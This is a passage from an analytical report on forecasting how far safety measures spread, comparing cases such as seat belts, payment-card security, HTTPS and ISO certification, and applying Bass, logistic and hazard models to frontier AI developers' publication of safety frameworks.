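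These figures describe Verizon's clients, who are mostly large firms and change from year to year, so part of each rise or fall may reflect a different set of companies. The cause of the recovery in 2020 is unclear. Verizon suggested that its own approach to managing compliance was helping, which is possible, but the claim also benefits its consulting business. Compliance was still not high after the recovery. Verizon's 2024 report found that fewer than half of organisations had shown a robust and lasting programme under the version of the standard that expired in March 2024.

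The body that writes the standard says that it does not enforce it (PCI Security Standards Council's *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018)), and leaves enforcement to card companies and banks. A new version took effect in April 2024, and Verizon thought then that it was too early to tell whether compliance would last longer. The final deadline for the new version's added requirements was 31 March 2025.

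### Web encryption and signed domain names

Two internet security measures, HTTPS and DNSSEC, faced similar obstacles but had very different results. HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website so nobody in between can read or alter it. DNSSEC protects an earlier step, when the domain name system looks up the numerical address that matches a website's name. DNSSEC adds a digital signature that shows the address is genuine. Both depend on the owners of millions of websites, most of whom know little about either.

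For years, mainly banks, shops and login pages used HTTPS. A site needed a certificate, and owners usually had to buy it, then install and renew it by hand. At the end of 2015, a nonprofit service called Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates that software could install and renew automatically. Google's Chrome browser started warning users in 2017 about unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it began to label every unencrypted page "not secure". By browser makers' counts, the encrypted share of page loads grew from less than half in 2015 to more than four-fifths in 2020. In Chrome, the share then levelled off at around 95 percent.

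Free certificates made encryption cheaper to adopt, and the warnings put pressure on site owners who hadn't adopted it. Nobody can say exactly how much each contributed, because they came within a few years of each other and Google also favoured encrypted sites in its search results. It seems unlikely that either would have been enough alone. Warnings would have angered owners who couldn't afford a certificate, and free certificates would have done little to persuade owners who saw no reason to want one.

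DNSSEC uses digital signatures to protect domain names from forged records. Engineers signed the top level of the domain name system in 2010, which made the measure practical everywhere, but only a few percent of names ending in .com are signed today. Signing protects only visitors whose internet provider checks signatures, and a mistake can make the site unreachable for those visitors. Browsers show no warning when a name is unsigned, so neither owners nor visitors notice the difference.

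The figure is higher in the Netherlands, where the organisation that runs the .nl domain gave companies selling domain names a discount for each name they signed. More than half of .nl names are now signed. Those companies manage thousands of names each, so the discount had to persuade only a few businesses to change their default settings. Anyone who treated individual website owners as the adopters would have missed how few businesses' decisions mattered.

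### Using the cases for AI

The table compares the six cases, with the two web measures in separate rows. "Years to plateau" counts from the start of the record or programme given in brackets.

| Measure | Level | Years to plateau | Enforcement | What restarted growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | About 91% | 22 (from the 1994 survey) | Fines, stronger in some states | Nothing clear since 2016 |
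| Measles vaccination | 95%, then a fall to 92.4% | Unknown, falling since 2019–20 | School entry rules with exemptions | Nothing yet |
| Hand hygiene | Median of 40% in studies before 2009 | Unknown | Mostly hospital managers | Observation raises the measured rate, perhaps only briefly |
| Responsible Care | 150 to 190 members, about a tenth of firms | About 10 (from 1989) | Self-assessment, then compulsory audits from 2005 | Nothing clear for membership |
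| Payment-card security | Peak of 55%, then 28% and 43% | 12 (from the 2004 standard) | Contracts with banks and card companies | A partial recovery in 2020, cause unclear |
| HTTPS | About 95% of page loads in Chrome | About 5 (from free certificates) | Browser warnings | Free certificates and warnings, after slow early growth |
| DNSSEC | A few percent of .com names | Little growth since 2010 | None for most owners | Discounts in the Netherlands |

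None of these percentages transfers directly to frontier AI developers. A figure such as 91 percent averages the behavior of millions of drivers, while the Seoul pledge has twenty signatories. Each company that publishes a framework therefore raises coverage by five points, and one chief executive's decision can end a plateau or start a decline.

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, is the closest match to frontier safety frameworks. A few large companies dominated its membership, all members suffered when one had an accident, and they assessed themselves against codes that set no specific targets. Frontier safety frameworks share much the same features. But chemical companies had to report their emissions to the government, which allowed outsiders to discover that members were not improving faster than non-members. AI developers publish nothing comparable about the risks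 they create, so researchers would have far more trouble finding out if frameworks had no effect on those risks. The nuclear industry is closer to frontier AI in its number of companies, but its institute could rely on a regulator with the power to close a plant.

Payment-card security is a reasonable comparison for protecting model weights from theft, because both depend on many controls that have to work every day. A developer could pass an audit in spring and neglect those controls by autumn. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, since a bank can refuse to process a shop's payments, while no single business partner has similar power over every frontier developer.

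The web case fits AI best if frontier developers are compared to browser makers. The few companies that make browsers changed the behaviour of millions of website owners by changing what users saw. A frontier developer could similarly make a safeguard the default for every firm that builds on its models. HTTPS is too optimistic a guide to whether developers themselves will adopt a costly measure, because nobody has the kind of power over them that Chrome has over websites.

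Seat belts, vaccination and hand hygiene are better analogies for the public, or for the many firms that deploy AI, than for a market of a few developers. Some of their lessons apply regardless of how many actors there are. Holdouts can be unusually dangerous, and an exemption that few people use can later become popular. Similarly, Anthropic's old exception for cases where rivals were reckless was little more than a footnote until the company broadened it. An audit that AI companies know about in advance may inflate compliance, as a visible observer does in a hospital.

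A more basic problem is that all six cases were chosen because adoption stalled or reversed at some point, so they cannot provide a base rate for how often that happens. If 20 of 100 safety measures had stalled, someone who looked for stalls and picked six would end up with six stalled measures. The same would be true if 90 had stalled. Statisticians call this selection bias, and it remains however accurate each case is.

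Looking only at stalled measures also distorts conclusions about causes. Several measures in the table had weak enforcement, but to conclude that weak enforcement makes adoption stall, a forecaster would also need to know how many successful measures had weak enforcement. Hybrid corn, for example, spread without any enforcement. A forecaster who looks only at famous successes can just as easily make the reverse error.

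A better method is to set a rule for choosing cases before looking at how they turned out, and then follow every case that fits. Nash's survey lists the seven American trade associations that had set up environmental codes by the late 1990s. A researcher could start by tracing these codes to the present and counting how many gained members, stalled or disappeared. The sample would be small. It would also omit associations that considered a code but never adopted one, so the count would probably still overstate how often such efforts succeed.

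## Fitting an adoption curve

Once a safety measure has its own adoption record, a forecaster can fit a curve to that record by choosing an equation, finding the values that bring it closest to past counts, and extending it into the future. The two usual equations, the logistic curve and the Bass model, produce an S-shaped curve like the one for hybrid corn adoption in Iowa. They work best for large groups in stable conditions. Frontier developers are a small group, and new laws, summits and accidents keep changing their situation, so forecasters need a different kind of model for them.

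### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The Belgian mathematician Pierre Verhulst introduced the logistic equation in 1838 to describe populations that grow until they run short of resources. For adoption, N is the number of adopters, K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate while adopters are still rare:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The left side is the number of new adopters per year. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1, and adopters multiply at the rate r. As N approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. Growth is fastest when N is exactly half of K. Starting from N₀ adopters, the number at time t is:

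N(t) = K ÷ (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀) × e^(−rt))

This equation can't explain how adoption begins, because with no adopters nothing ever happens. The marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model in 1969 that solves the problem by letting some people adopt without copying anyone:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far. If m is the market size, meaning the number who will ever adopt, then the number of adopters is m × F. The hazard rate is p + qF. The coefficient p is the part that doesn't depend on other adopters, for example because a salesman or a regulator persuaded the company. The coefficient q measures imitation, which adds more to the hazard rate as F rises. Starting from zero adopters, the solution is:

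F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) ÷ (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

If p is zero, the curve is logistic. If q is zero, the hazard rate is constant, so adoption is fastest at the start and then slows.

Across many past products, p has averaged about 0.03 a year and q about 0.38. The table applies these values to 1,000 firms that will all eventually adopt.

| Year | New adopters | Total at end of year | Hazard rate at end of year |
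|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 4.4% |
| 2 | 49 | 85 | 6.2% |
| 3 | 65 | 151 | 8.7% |
| 4 | 83 | 233 | 11.9% |
| 5 | 98 | 331 | 15.6% |
| 6 | 108 | 439 | 19.7% |
| 7 | 110 | 549 | 23.9% |
| 8 | 103 | 652 | 27.8% |
| 9 | 89 | 741 | 31.1% |
| 10 | 72 | 813 | 33.9% |

Adoption peaks when:

t = ln(q/p) ÷ (p + q) = ln(12.67) ÷ 0.41 ≈ 6.2 years

By then 46 percent of the firms have adopted. As with the Iowa farmers, the curve then flattens, although the hazard rate keeps rising. Over the whole process, about 206 of the 1,000 firms adopt independently and 794 by imitation.

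The model does not show what share of all firms the 1,000 represent, and m is hard to estimate from early counts. A high q means only that adoption sped up as adopters accumulated. Falling costs or a deadline could have the same effect, so the equation alone does not justify the label "imitation".

The coefficient q can be negative if each adopter makes the measure less attractive to those that haven't adopted it. With p at 0.1 and q at −0.2, adoption stops at half of the potential market, where the two effects cancel out. Free-riding on other companies' safety work could produce a curve like this.

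### Adding a law, a price change or an accident

Bass and two colleagues published a generalised version in 1994, which multiplies the hazard rate by a factor x that can change over time:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F) × x(t)

The factor x multiplies the hazard rate and is 1 in ordinary conditions. In the original version of the model, x depends on percentage changes in price and advertising. If a 10 percent price cut raises the hazard rate by 15 percent, x is 1.15 in the year of the cut. When prices fall by the same percentage every year, x is constant, and the result is an ordinary Bass curve that runs faster. This helps explain why the simple Bass model often fits past sales well even though it ignores prices.

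A forecaster can use the same factor to model a law. If a law doubles the hazard rate of the 1,000 firms during years 5 and 6, the firms make four years of ordinary progress in two years, and 652 have adopted by the end of year 6, compared with 439 in the table. A forecaster could model an accident as a shorter, larger increase. If the hazard rate triples for three months at the start of year 5, about 305 firms have adopted by the end of those months, compared with 256 otherwise.

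In both examples adoption happens earlier, but the eventual total is still 1,000. A law that also compels firms that would never have volunteered has to be modeled as a larger m. So does a subsidy that permanently makes a measure affordable to more firms, because a one-off price cut affects x only while the price is changing. Since x can't be less than zero, F can never fall, so the model can't represent firms abandoning a measure.

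The main difficulty is choosing x in advance. A company that has changed its prices many times can estimate the effect from its own sales. Nobody has a comparable series of AI safety laws or AI accidents, so for now any choice of x would be a judgement based on other fields.

### Why twenty companies need another model

The Bass curve gives an average, and large groups stay close to it. For 2,000 firms, the curve in the table predicts about 220 adopters in year 7, the peak year. If the firms decide independently, the actual number will usually be within about 14 of that. For 20 firms, the curve predicts 2.2 adopters in the same year, and the usual deviation is 1.4. There is about a 10 percent chance that none of the 20 adopts that year, which an observer could easily mistake for a plateau.

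AI developers are also less independent than this calculation assumes. They attend the same summits and face many of the same laws, so a single event can affect several of them at once.

A hazard model suits such a group better. It treats each company in each period as a separate yes-or-no event. Every company that has not yet adopted has a chance h of adopting in the period, and h can depend on both the date and the company. A common form uses the logarithm of the odds:

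ln(h ÷ (1 − h)) = a + b × (deadline in this period) + c × (company covered by a law)

The bracketed terms are 1 if true and 0 if not. The forecaster chooses the values of a, b and c that make the observed sequence of adoptions most probable.

Some companies may never adopt in any conditions like the present ones. If s is their share, the chance that a randomly chosen company has still not adopted after T periods is:

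s + (1 − s) × (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

With enough time the product shrinks to zero, and coverage levels off at 1 − s. Medical statisticians call this a cure model, because they use it for diseases that never return in some patients.

#### Applying it to the framework count

The next table applies this to the twenty Seoul signatories. The calculation assumes that all of them could publish a framework at any time during the period, and it uses the inferred count of five frameworks at the end of 2024.

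| Period | Companies without a framework at the start | Published | Chance per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 2024 | 17 | 2 | 9% |
| January to March 2025, around the summit deadline | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 8 | 0 | 0% |

A Bass or logistic curve would have given wrong estimates for the middle row. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 20 that passes through the single framework of September 2023 and the twelve of March 2025 needs a q of about 2.2 a year, nearly six times the usual value. It implies nine frameworks at the end of 2024, when there were probably five. It also predicts about 18 frameworks by December 2025 and 19 by March 2026, but the count was still twelve on both dates.

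The curve fails because its equation contains no dates, so it can explain a burst of adoption only by imitation, which would lead to more adoption. A burst caused by a deadline should instead be followed by less adoption if, as seems likely here, the deadline mainly brought forward frameworks that companies already planned to publish.

A hazard model can use a separate probability of publication for the deadline quarter. Outside that quarter, companies published two frameworks in about 55 company-quarters (each is one company without a framework for one quarter), a rate of 3.7 percent per quarter. The table compares three assumptions about the eight remaining companies.

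| Assumption | Chance that none of the eight publishes in a year | Expected publications in a further year |
|---|---|---|
| All might publish, at the 9% rate from before the deadline | 5% | 2.5 |
| All might publish, at 3.7% per quarter | 30% | 1.1 |
| None will ever publish | 100% | 0 |

The first assumption looks doubtful. The third fits perfectly, but only because it was written to match a known outcome. It makes the lack of new frameworks just over three times as probable as the second does. A mixture of willing and unwilling companies would fit as well. The rate of 3.7 percent is very uncertain because it is based on two events, and its 95 percent interval is about 0.4 to 13 percent. For a year without a new deadline, a reasonable forecast is zero to two more frameworks.

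Applying the 47 percent again at another deadline would probably be too optimistic. These eight companies have already missed one deadline, so they are likely to be less responsive than the seven that met it.

### A test on rooftop solar panels

Souyris, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared several of these models directly in *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems*, using records of home solar installations in Austin, Texas. They fitted each model to 33 quarters of data, from the start of 2004 to early 2012, then predicted the number of new adopters in each of the next five quarters.

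| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Bass model of total installations | 47.2% |
| Household choice, with no thought for the future | 43.4% |
| Household choice, anticipating costs but not neighbours' decisions | 26.4% |
| Hazard model for each household | 21.8% |
| Household choice, anticipating both | 15.6% |

In the most accurate model, each household decides every quarter whether to install solar panels or wait. Its choice depends on the savings on its electricity bills, the cost after rebates and tax credits, and the number of homes within a mile that already have panels. A household that waits may get a lower price but risks missing the rebate.

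Souyris and colleagues attribute the Bass model's poor result to timing. By 2013 only 6.4 percent of potential adopters had installed panels, so the data did not yet show an S-shape. The fitted values, a p of 0.0005 and a q of 0.046 per quarter, put the peak in new installations about 24 years after the start, long after the data end. The Bass model also treats all households alike, but 21.4 percent of potential adopters with homes worth over $300,000 had installed panels, compared with 2.8 percent of the others.

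The gap between 47 and 16 percent probably overstates the advantage of modelling household decisions, because the researchers tried about thirty versions of their model and chose among them partly by their errors in the same five quarters. The error was also sensitive to small changes in the model. It rose to 54.7 percent, worse than the Bass model's, when they used the logarithm of the number of neighbours with panels instead of the number itself. The hazard model may be more useful to other forecasters, since it is much simpler and still roughly halved the Bass model's error.

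The study also shows another way to handle never-adopters. Austin's utility served about 170,000 single-family homes, but many had too little sun or too much tree cover for solar panels to pay for themselves. The researchers excluded homes that scored too low on an index of sun, tree cover, house size and house value, which left 42,384 potential adopters. A forecaster could similarly exclude AI companies for which a safety measure makes no sense before estimating how many of the rest will refuse.

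In their simulations of other rebate policies, adoption sped up as the rebate's announced end date approached, then dropped afterward. Offering the rebate for longer did not always produce more adopters. The framework count followed a similar pattern around its deadline, although the companies were fulfilling a commitment rather than responding to a financial incentive, as the simulated households were.

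### Forecasts of ISO certificates

ISO 9000 is a family of international standards for managing quality. Companies often seek certification because their customers ask for it, and they must pass an outside body's assessment to get it. This makes ISO 9000 a better comparison than solar panels for the thousands of firms that deploy AI. Enough time has also passed to check the forecasts.

Franceschini, Galetto and Giannì (2004), in *A New Forecasting Model for the Diffusion of ISO 9000 Standard Certifications*, fitted logistic curves to certificate numbers in six European countries, using data up to 2000 or 2001. They measured certificates as a percentage of each country's corporations and shifted each curve down slightly so that it started at zero. The curves fitted the data closely, and they concluded that several countries were nearing saturation.

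*ISO 9001 certification forecasting models* (Sampaio, Saraiva and Rodrigues) gives the number of certificates per 1,000 inhabitants in 2005. Multiplying this figure by each country's approximate population and dividing by the number of corporations in the original study gives a rough comparison.

| Country | Forecast ceiling | 95% interval for the ceiling | Approximate level in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
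| Italy | 13.1% | 12.7–13.5% | 20% |
| United Kingdom | 9.6% | 9.1–10.0% | 7% |
| Germany | 8.1% | 7.4–8.9% | 9% |
| Netherlands | 6.9% | 6.6–7.2% | 5.6% |
| Spain | 3.0% | 2.6–3.4% | 6.3% |
| France | 2.0% | 1.9–2.2% | 2.7% |

Only Germany came close to its interval. Spain had about twice as many certificates as its supposed maximum, while Britain and the Netherlands were well below the levels they were predicted to have nearly reached by then. Some of the excess in Italy, Spain and France may reflect growth in the number of corporations. But for Italy's certificates to equal 13 percent of its corporations, the number of corporations would have had to grow by about 50 percent within four years, and it had grown by only 27 percent in the previous five.

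Sampaio and colleagues also noticed that Italy had passed its forecast ceiling, and put the certified share of Italian companies at 42 percent. That figure must have a different denominator, because Italy's certificates equaled only about 20 percent of the number of corporations that Franceschini and colleagues counted.

The intervals were far too narrow because they covered only the uncertainty in fitting a logistic curve to past data, not the possibility that the logistic was the wrong curve or that its ceiling would move. Franceschini and colleagues stated that their model assumes no outside interference, such as new laws or a change in competition, but there was at least one such change when the standard itself was revised in 2000. The number of British and Irish certificates fell a year after companies began moving to the new version.

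A logistic curve can't represent a fall. Marimon Viadiu, Heras and Casadesús (2009) pointed out in *ISO 9000 and ISO 14000 standards* that earlier projections, including the logistic ones, had used no data from countries where certificates were clearly declining. *ISO 14001 diffusion* (Casadesús, Marimon Viadiu and Heras, 2008), which came after those projections and was better informed, applied logistic curves to the related environmental standard and sorted countries into expansionist, mature and retrocessive patterns. Its classification did not last. It put Japan and Spain among the expansionist countries on data up to 2007, but by 2013 certificates for both standards were falling relative to national income in both countries (Prestanicola, Galetto and Marimon, 2016, *The evolution of intensity certification in ISO 9001 and ISO14001*). In Spain, companies gave up 13,504 quality certificates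 in 2009 alone.

Sampaio and colleagues instead assumed that no ceiling was near. They extended the recent worldwide trend in a straight line and forecast 1,253,594 certificates for 2009. The actual figure was 1,065,785 (Saraiva, 2011), so the forecast was 18 percent too high. Their 95 percent interval was much wider than the logistic ones and did contain the result. By 2014 the total had grown only to 1,138,155, still below the 1,372,344 they had forecast for 2010.

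### Which model to use, and how to tell that it is failing

The number of adopters considerably narrows the choice of model. For the thousands of firms that deploy AI, a Bass or logistic curve is a reasonable starting point if surveys have counted the same measure in the same way for several years. For the few frontier developers, a hazard model is better, even if the forecaster has to set some of its values by judgement.

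| Model | When to use it | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Thousands of adopters, stable rules, and growth that has clearly begun to slow | The estimated ceiling moves outside its earlier interval when new data arrive, or the count falls |
| Bass | Thousands of adopters and a record that reaches at least the peak in new adopters | p is negative, q is far above 0.5 a year, or the errors are all on one side for several periods |
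| Generalised Bass | As for Bass, with dated events whose effects the forecaster can estimate from earlier ones | Adoption drops below the old curve after the event, which suggests that the event only brought decisions forward |
| Hazard model with never-adopters | A small group of named companies, or a large one with individual records | Companies that the model rates as likely adopters keep holding out, or supposed never-adopters adopt |
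| Model of individual decisions | Detailed data on costs and on each potential adopter | Small changes to its equations produce large changes in the forecast |

A forecaster can test a model by hiding the last part of the record, fitting the model to the rest, and predicting the hidden part. This is a better check than a close fit to past counts, which even the Italian curve had. The forecaster should compare the model's errors with those of two very simple forecasts, that nothing will change and that the latest growth will continue. For the frameworks, a model fitted to the counts up to March 2025 would have had to beat a forecast that the count would stay at twelve, which was exactly right.

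## Estimating where adoption will level off

The forecasts of ISO 9000 certificates went wrong mainly because their ceilings were wrong. Early adoption figures reveal little about the ceiling, as two invented logistic curves show. Both have a growth rate of 0.8 a year. The first has a ceiling of 60 percent and reaches half of it at year 5. The second has a ceiling of 95 percent and reaches half of that at year 5.57.

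| Year | Coverage with a 60% ceiling | Coverage with a 95% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 10.1% | 10.8% |
| 4 | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 30.0% | 36.9% |
| 6 | 41.4% | 55.6% |
| 8 | 55.0% | 83.1% |
| 10 | 58.9% | 92.3% |

A survey of 1,000 firms has a margin of error of about two percentage points at year 3 and two and a half at year 4, so a single survey couldn't reliably distinguish the curves until year 5. By then, adoption on the lower curve is already at its fastest. The curves stay close at first because the ceiling slows growth very little while few firms have adopted. At year 3, coverage is growing at a rate of 0.67 a year on the first curve and 0.71 on the second.

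### How many adopters it takes to find the ceiling

Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, proved how late in the process a forecaster can first estimate the ceiling. They used a version of the Bass model in which adoptions arrive at random. If k people have adopted so far and N eventually will, new adoptions arrive at an average rate of:

(a + qk) × (1 − k/N)

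Here q is the imitation coefficient, and a is the number of people a year who would adopt at the start without copying anyone.

The first bracket, which doesn't contain N, determines how quickly adoption speeds up, so every adoption from the start helps a forecaster estimate q. If nearly all adoption is by imitation, 100 adoptions are enough to estimate q to within roughly 10 percent, however large N is.

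N appears only in the second bracket. With ten adopters, that bracket equals 0.990 if N is 1,000 and 0.995 if N is 2,000. Doubling the ceiling changes the expected wait for the next adopter by only half a percent, while actual waits typically differ from their average by about 100%. The effect becomes easier to detect as k rises, because each new adoption adds information about N roughly in proportion to k². The total information from the first n adoptions therefore grows roughly with n³.

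Baek and colleagues then applied the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result that gives the smallest error an unbiased estimate can have. An unbiased estimate is neither too high nor too low on average. For the ceiling, the squared error, as a fraction of N², is at least of the order of:

N² ÷ n³

This falls below 1 only when n passes about N^(2/3). That is 100 adopters if 1,000 people will eventually adopt, and 10,000 if a million will.

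Their result about timing follows from this. When adoption spreads by imitation, it grows almost exponentially at first, so the time needed to reach a given number of adopters is proportional to the logarithm of that number. The logarithm of N^(2/3) is two-thirds of the logarithm of N. New adoptions peak when about half of N have adopted, and for very large N the logarithm of N/2 is close to that of N. A forecaster therefore has to wait at least two-thirds of the time to the peak. This fraction is smaller if many people adopt independently.

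Reaching N^(2/3) adopters is only a minimum, because the error at that point can still be as large as the ceiling itself. The next table applies the exact form of the bound to the 1,000 firms from the earlier Bass example, whose new adoptions peak after 6.2 years. It generously assumes that the forecaster already knows a and q.

| Adopters so far | Year | Smallest possible standard error of the ceiling |
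|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 160% |
| 200 | 3.6 | 52% |
| 300 | 4.7 | 26% |
| 400 | 5.6 | 15% |
| 500 | 6.6 | 9% |

These firms reach 100 adopters when about a third of the time to the peak has passed, because many of them adopt independently. But an estimate made at that point has an error of 160 percent, which makes it useless. The forecaster has to wait until three-quarters of the time to the peak has passed to get the error down to about 25 percent.

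Baek and colleagues tested the theory on records of 100 electronics products on Amazon, using customer reviews as a stand-in for sales. They fitted the model to the early part of each record and compared the resulting ceiling with the one fitted to the whole record. Average errors stayed above the theoretical minimum, and once they were small they shrank at about the rate the formula implies. The test is limited because the full-record ceiling, used as the true value, was itself an estimate from the model, and because the sample included only products with more than four years of reviews, which excludes early failures.

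A second test, on flu seasons in ten American regions, shows more clearly that the errors come from not knowing the ceiling. The researchers used a model to predict the largest number of people ill at once. Two-thirds of the way to the peak, about half of the predictions were wrong by more than 50 percent, and at the peak about 40 percent were still that far off. The researchers then gave the model the effective population size, which is the equivalent of the ceiling and which no real forecaster would know. With that information, almost 90 percent of the predictions were within 50 percent of the correct number by the two-thirds point.

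The theorem applies only to large populations in which the adopters so far are a small fraction of the eventual total, so it doesn't apply to the twenty signatories of the Seoul pledge. Their maximum is known, and the uncertainty is over which of the remaining eight will ever publish a framework. The theorem also covers only unbiased estimates made from the adoption record alone. A forecaster who adds outside evidence about the ceiling can do better, but risks making estimates that are consistently too high or too low.

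### Why fitted ceilings are often too low

Analysts usually fit a Bass curve with nonlinear least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared differences from the data. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) examines a pattern in studies that used such models, in which the estimated ceiling was often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed, whatever that number was.

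In a study of twelve innovations, the model was refitted as later data came in. When observed coverage rose by 10 percent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 percent on average, and the imitation coefficient fell by about 10 percent. If that ratio held throughout, a doubling of coverage would raise the estimated ceiling by about 43 percent. A forecaster who estimated a ceiling of 42 percent when coverage was 20 percent would estimate 60 percent when coverage reached 40 percent.

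To find the cause, Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated adoption that followed the Bass model exactly, apart from random noise. The estimates drifted by about the same amount, so the drift can occur even when the market doesn't change. The data are too thin to determine all the coefficients at once, and a low ceiling with strong imitation can fit about as well as a higher ceiling with weaker imitation. In conditions typical of marketing, the estimated ceiling could be 20 percent too low and the imitation coefficient 30 percent too high. The size of the bias depended on the noise in the data, the number of data points, and how far coverage still was from its true ceiling.

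Real ceilings can also rise, for example because the population grows or prices fall, and this would produce the same drift. Van den Bulte and Lilien added coefficients to the model to account for such influences, but this made the drift larger for six innovations.

A forecaster can't correct the bias just by adding 20 percent. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the estimates can drift in opposite directions, depending on how skewed the adoption curve is. The ISO ceilings were too low for Spain and too high for Britain. A more useful precaution is to refit the curve without the last few periods, then add them back one at a time. If the estimated ceiling rises with each added period, the forecaster should expect it to keep rising and not treat the latest estimate as the level where adoption will stop.

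### A fitted ceiling for solar panels in Catalonia

*An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (Callau-Boix, Toral and Colet, 2026) shows how hard it is to judge a fitted ceiling even after growth has slowed. The study used the Catalan government's register of solar systems that supply their owners with electricity, and treated those under 10 kilowatts as residential. It fitted a logistic curve to the monthly totals for residential systems from June 2016 to May 2024. New installations peaked in January 2023, and the fitted ceiling was 118,600, with a standard error of only 1,200.

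They describe this ceiling as 6 percent above the number already installed and conclude that growth is quickly approaching saturation. But the 112,086 installations in that comparison include larger, non-residential systems, which the curve leaves out. The ceiling was about 15 percent above the comparable count of 102,858 systems under 10 kilowatts. The standard error also understates the uncertainty. Like the ISO intervals, it assumes the curve is correct. And because each monthly total includes every earlier fluctuation, the 96 totals contain much less information than 96 independent observations would.

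The study's data extend sixteen months past the peak, which is a clear advantage over an early forecast. Installations did slow sharply afterwards. Catalonia added 42,291 systems of all sizes in 2023, according to Sostenible.cat, and 14,873 in 2025, according to Noticias Ambientales' *Catalonia connects 40 self-consumption solar installations per day*.

Those later figures allow a rough test of the curve, which implies about 5,100 new residential systems in 2025. Noticias Ambientales reports 6,519 new systems under 5 kilowatts that year and another 6,967 between 5 and 25 kilowatts, so the number under 10 kilowatts was between 6,519 and 13,486. Growth therefore exceeded the forecast by at least a quarter, and probably by much more, since the typical home system is close to 5 kilowatts. This would be expected if the fitted ceiling was too low.

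It is less clear whether adoption has already passed the ceiling. Clúster de l'Energia's *Catalonia surpasses 125,000 operational solar self-consumption installations* gives a total of 126,752 at the end of 2024, which is above the residential ceiling of 118,600. But only 84.3 percent of those installations, or about 106,900, were for domestic use, so a forecaster who relied on the total would have rejected the forecast too early.

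The slowdown could also have a cause other than running out of willing households. The peak came while electricity prices were high (from the second half of 2021 until autumn 2023) and a Catalan subsidy was open (from December 2021 to December 2023). Callau-Boix and colleagues compared the pace of adoption each month with the fitted curve and found that adoption ran faster than the curve from late 2022 to mid-2023 and then slowed. They link this to the subsidy and to public concern about electricity prices, which they measured by Google searches. Their calculation assumes the ceiling of 118,600, so it isn't evidence for that ceiling.

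If adoption were really levelling off, the fitted ceiling would also stay near 118,600 in refits that end at different dates, and there would be an independent reason why most remaining households will never install panels. Catalonia has about a million residential buildings, so the ceiling is roughly 12 percent of them. Many are apartment blocks, where neighbours share a small roof and have to agree to install panels, and the study found far fewer installations per person in places with tall buildings. A count of houses with suitable roofs and no panels would therefore be a better check on the ceiling than a curve that fits the data more closely.

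### Starting from comparable cases

Early data can't determine the ceiling, so a forecaster needs another source for it. Forecasters using Bayesian methods start with a prior, the probabilities they assign to possible ceilings before seeing the data, and revise it as data arrive. They can base the prior on the adoption levels that comparable measures reached.

Suppose a forecaster finds ten comparable measures, of which seven levelled off near 60 percent and three near 95 percent. The chance of the higher ceiling is then 30 percent, or odds of 3 to 7. The forecaster expects one of the two curves at the start of this section and surveys 1,000 firms each year. The rule for updating is:

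new odds = old odds × (chance of the survey result under the 95% ceiling ÷ chance of it under the 60% ceiling)

At year 3, the survey finds 108 adopters, exactly the number the higher curve predicts. That result is only 1.3 times as probable under the higher ceiling as under the lower one, so the chance of the higher ceiling rises from 30 to 36 percent. At year 4, a new survey finds 211 adopters, again matching the higher curve. This result is 7.3 times as probable under the higher ceiling, so the chance of that ceiling rises to 81 percent. The average of the two ceilings, weighted by their chances, rises from 70.5 percent at the start to 73 percent at year 3 and 88 percent at year 4.

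The example considers only two curves, which makes the ceiling seem easier to learn than it is. A curve with a 60 percent ceiling that reached its midpoint at year 4.8 instead of year 5 would predict 11.5 and 20.7 percent, within the margin of error of both surveys. A real forecast should spread its prior over a range of ceilings, growth rates and starting dates, and the probability of the higher ceiling would then rise more slowly. It should also give every possible ceiling some probability, because no amount of data can raise a probability that starts at zero. Any bias in the choice of cases also biases the prior, so choosing measures because they stalled would shift it toward lower ceilings.

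Baek and colleagues used a similar idea to forecast COVID-19 cases across the United States in spring 2020. They first estimated the effective population in regions where new infections had already peaked. They used those estimates to predict the effective population of other regions from characteristics such as age, family size and how urban the region was, and then fitted the rest of the model. Well before the target date, this gave much smaller errors than fitting everything at once, and close to the date the errors were similar. Someone forecasting how many hospitals will audit their AI systems could likewise estimate the ceiling from industries or countries that started earlier, if the differences between them help explain why their ceilings differ.

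In *Predicting future insurance markets*, Maier and Scherer (2026) forecast the number of privately owned battery-electric cars in Germany up to 2040, using a Bayesian Bass model and quarterly registrations up to January 2026. They based their priors for the coefficients p and q on a collection of past products. When they used car-specific estimates instead, the initial forecasts differed, but the two sets of forecasts became similar once they updated the model with the registration data.

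Maier and Scherer judged the model's estimate of the ceiling inadequate, probably because the market was at too early a stage. They instead fixed the ceiling at 41 million cars, assuming that most private cars will eventually be electric. The theorem's formula requires about 119,000 adopters to estimate a ceiling of that size, and Germany already had 89,000 of these cars in July 2020. The market must have passed the minimum long before 2026, yet the estimate still failed. The theorem allows only for randomness in individual decisions and leaves out how real markets react to subsidies and prices.

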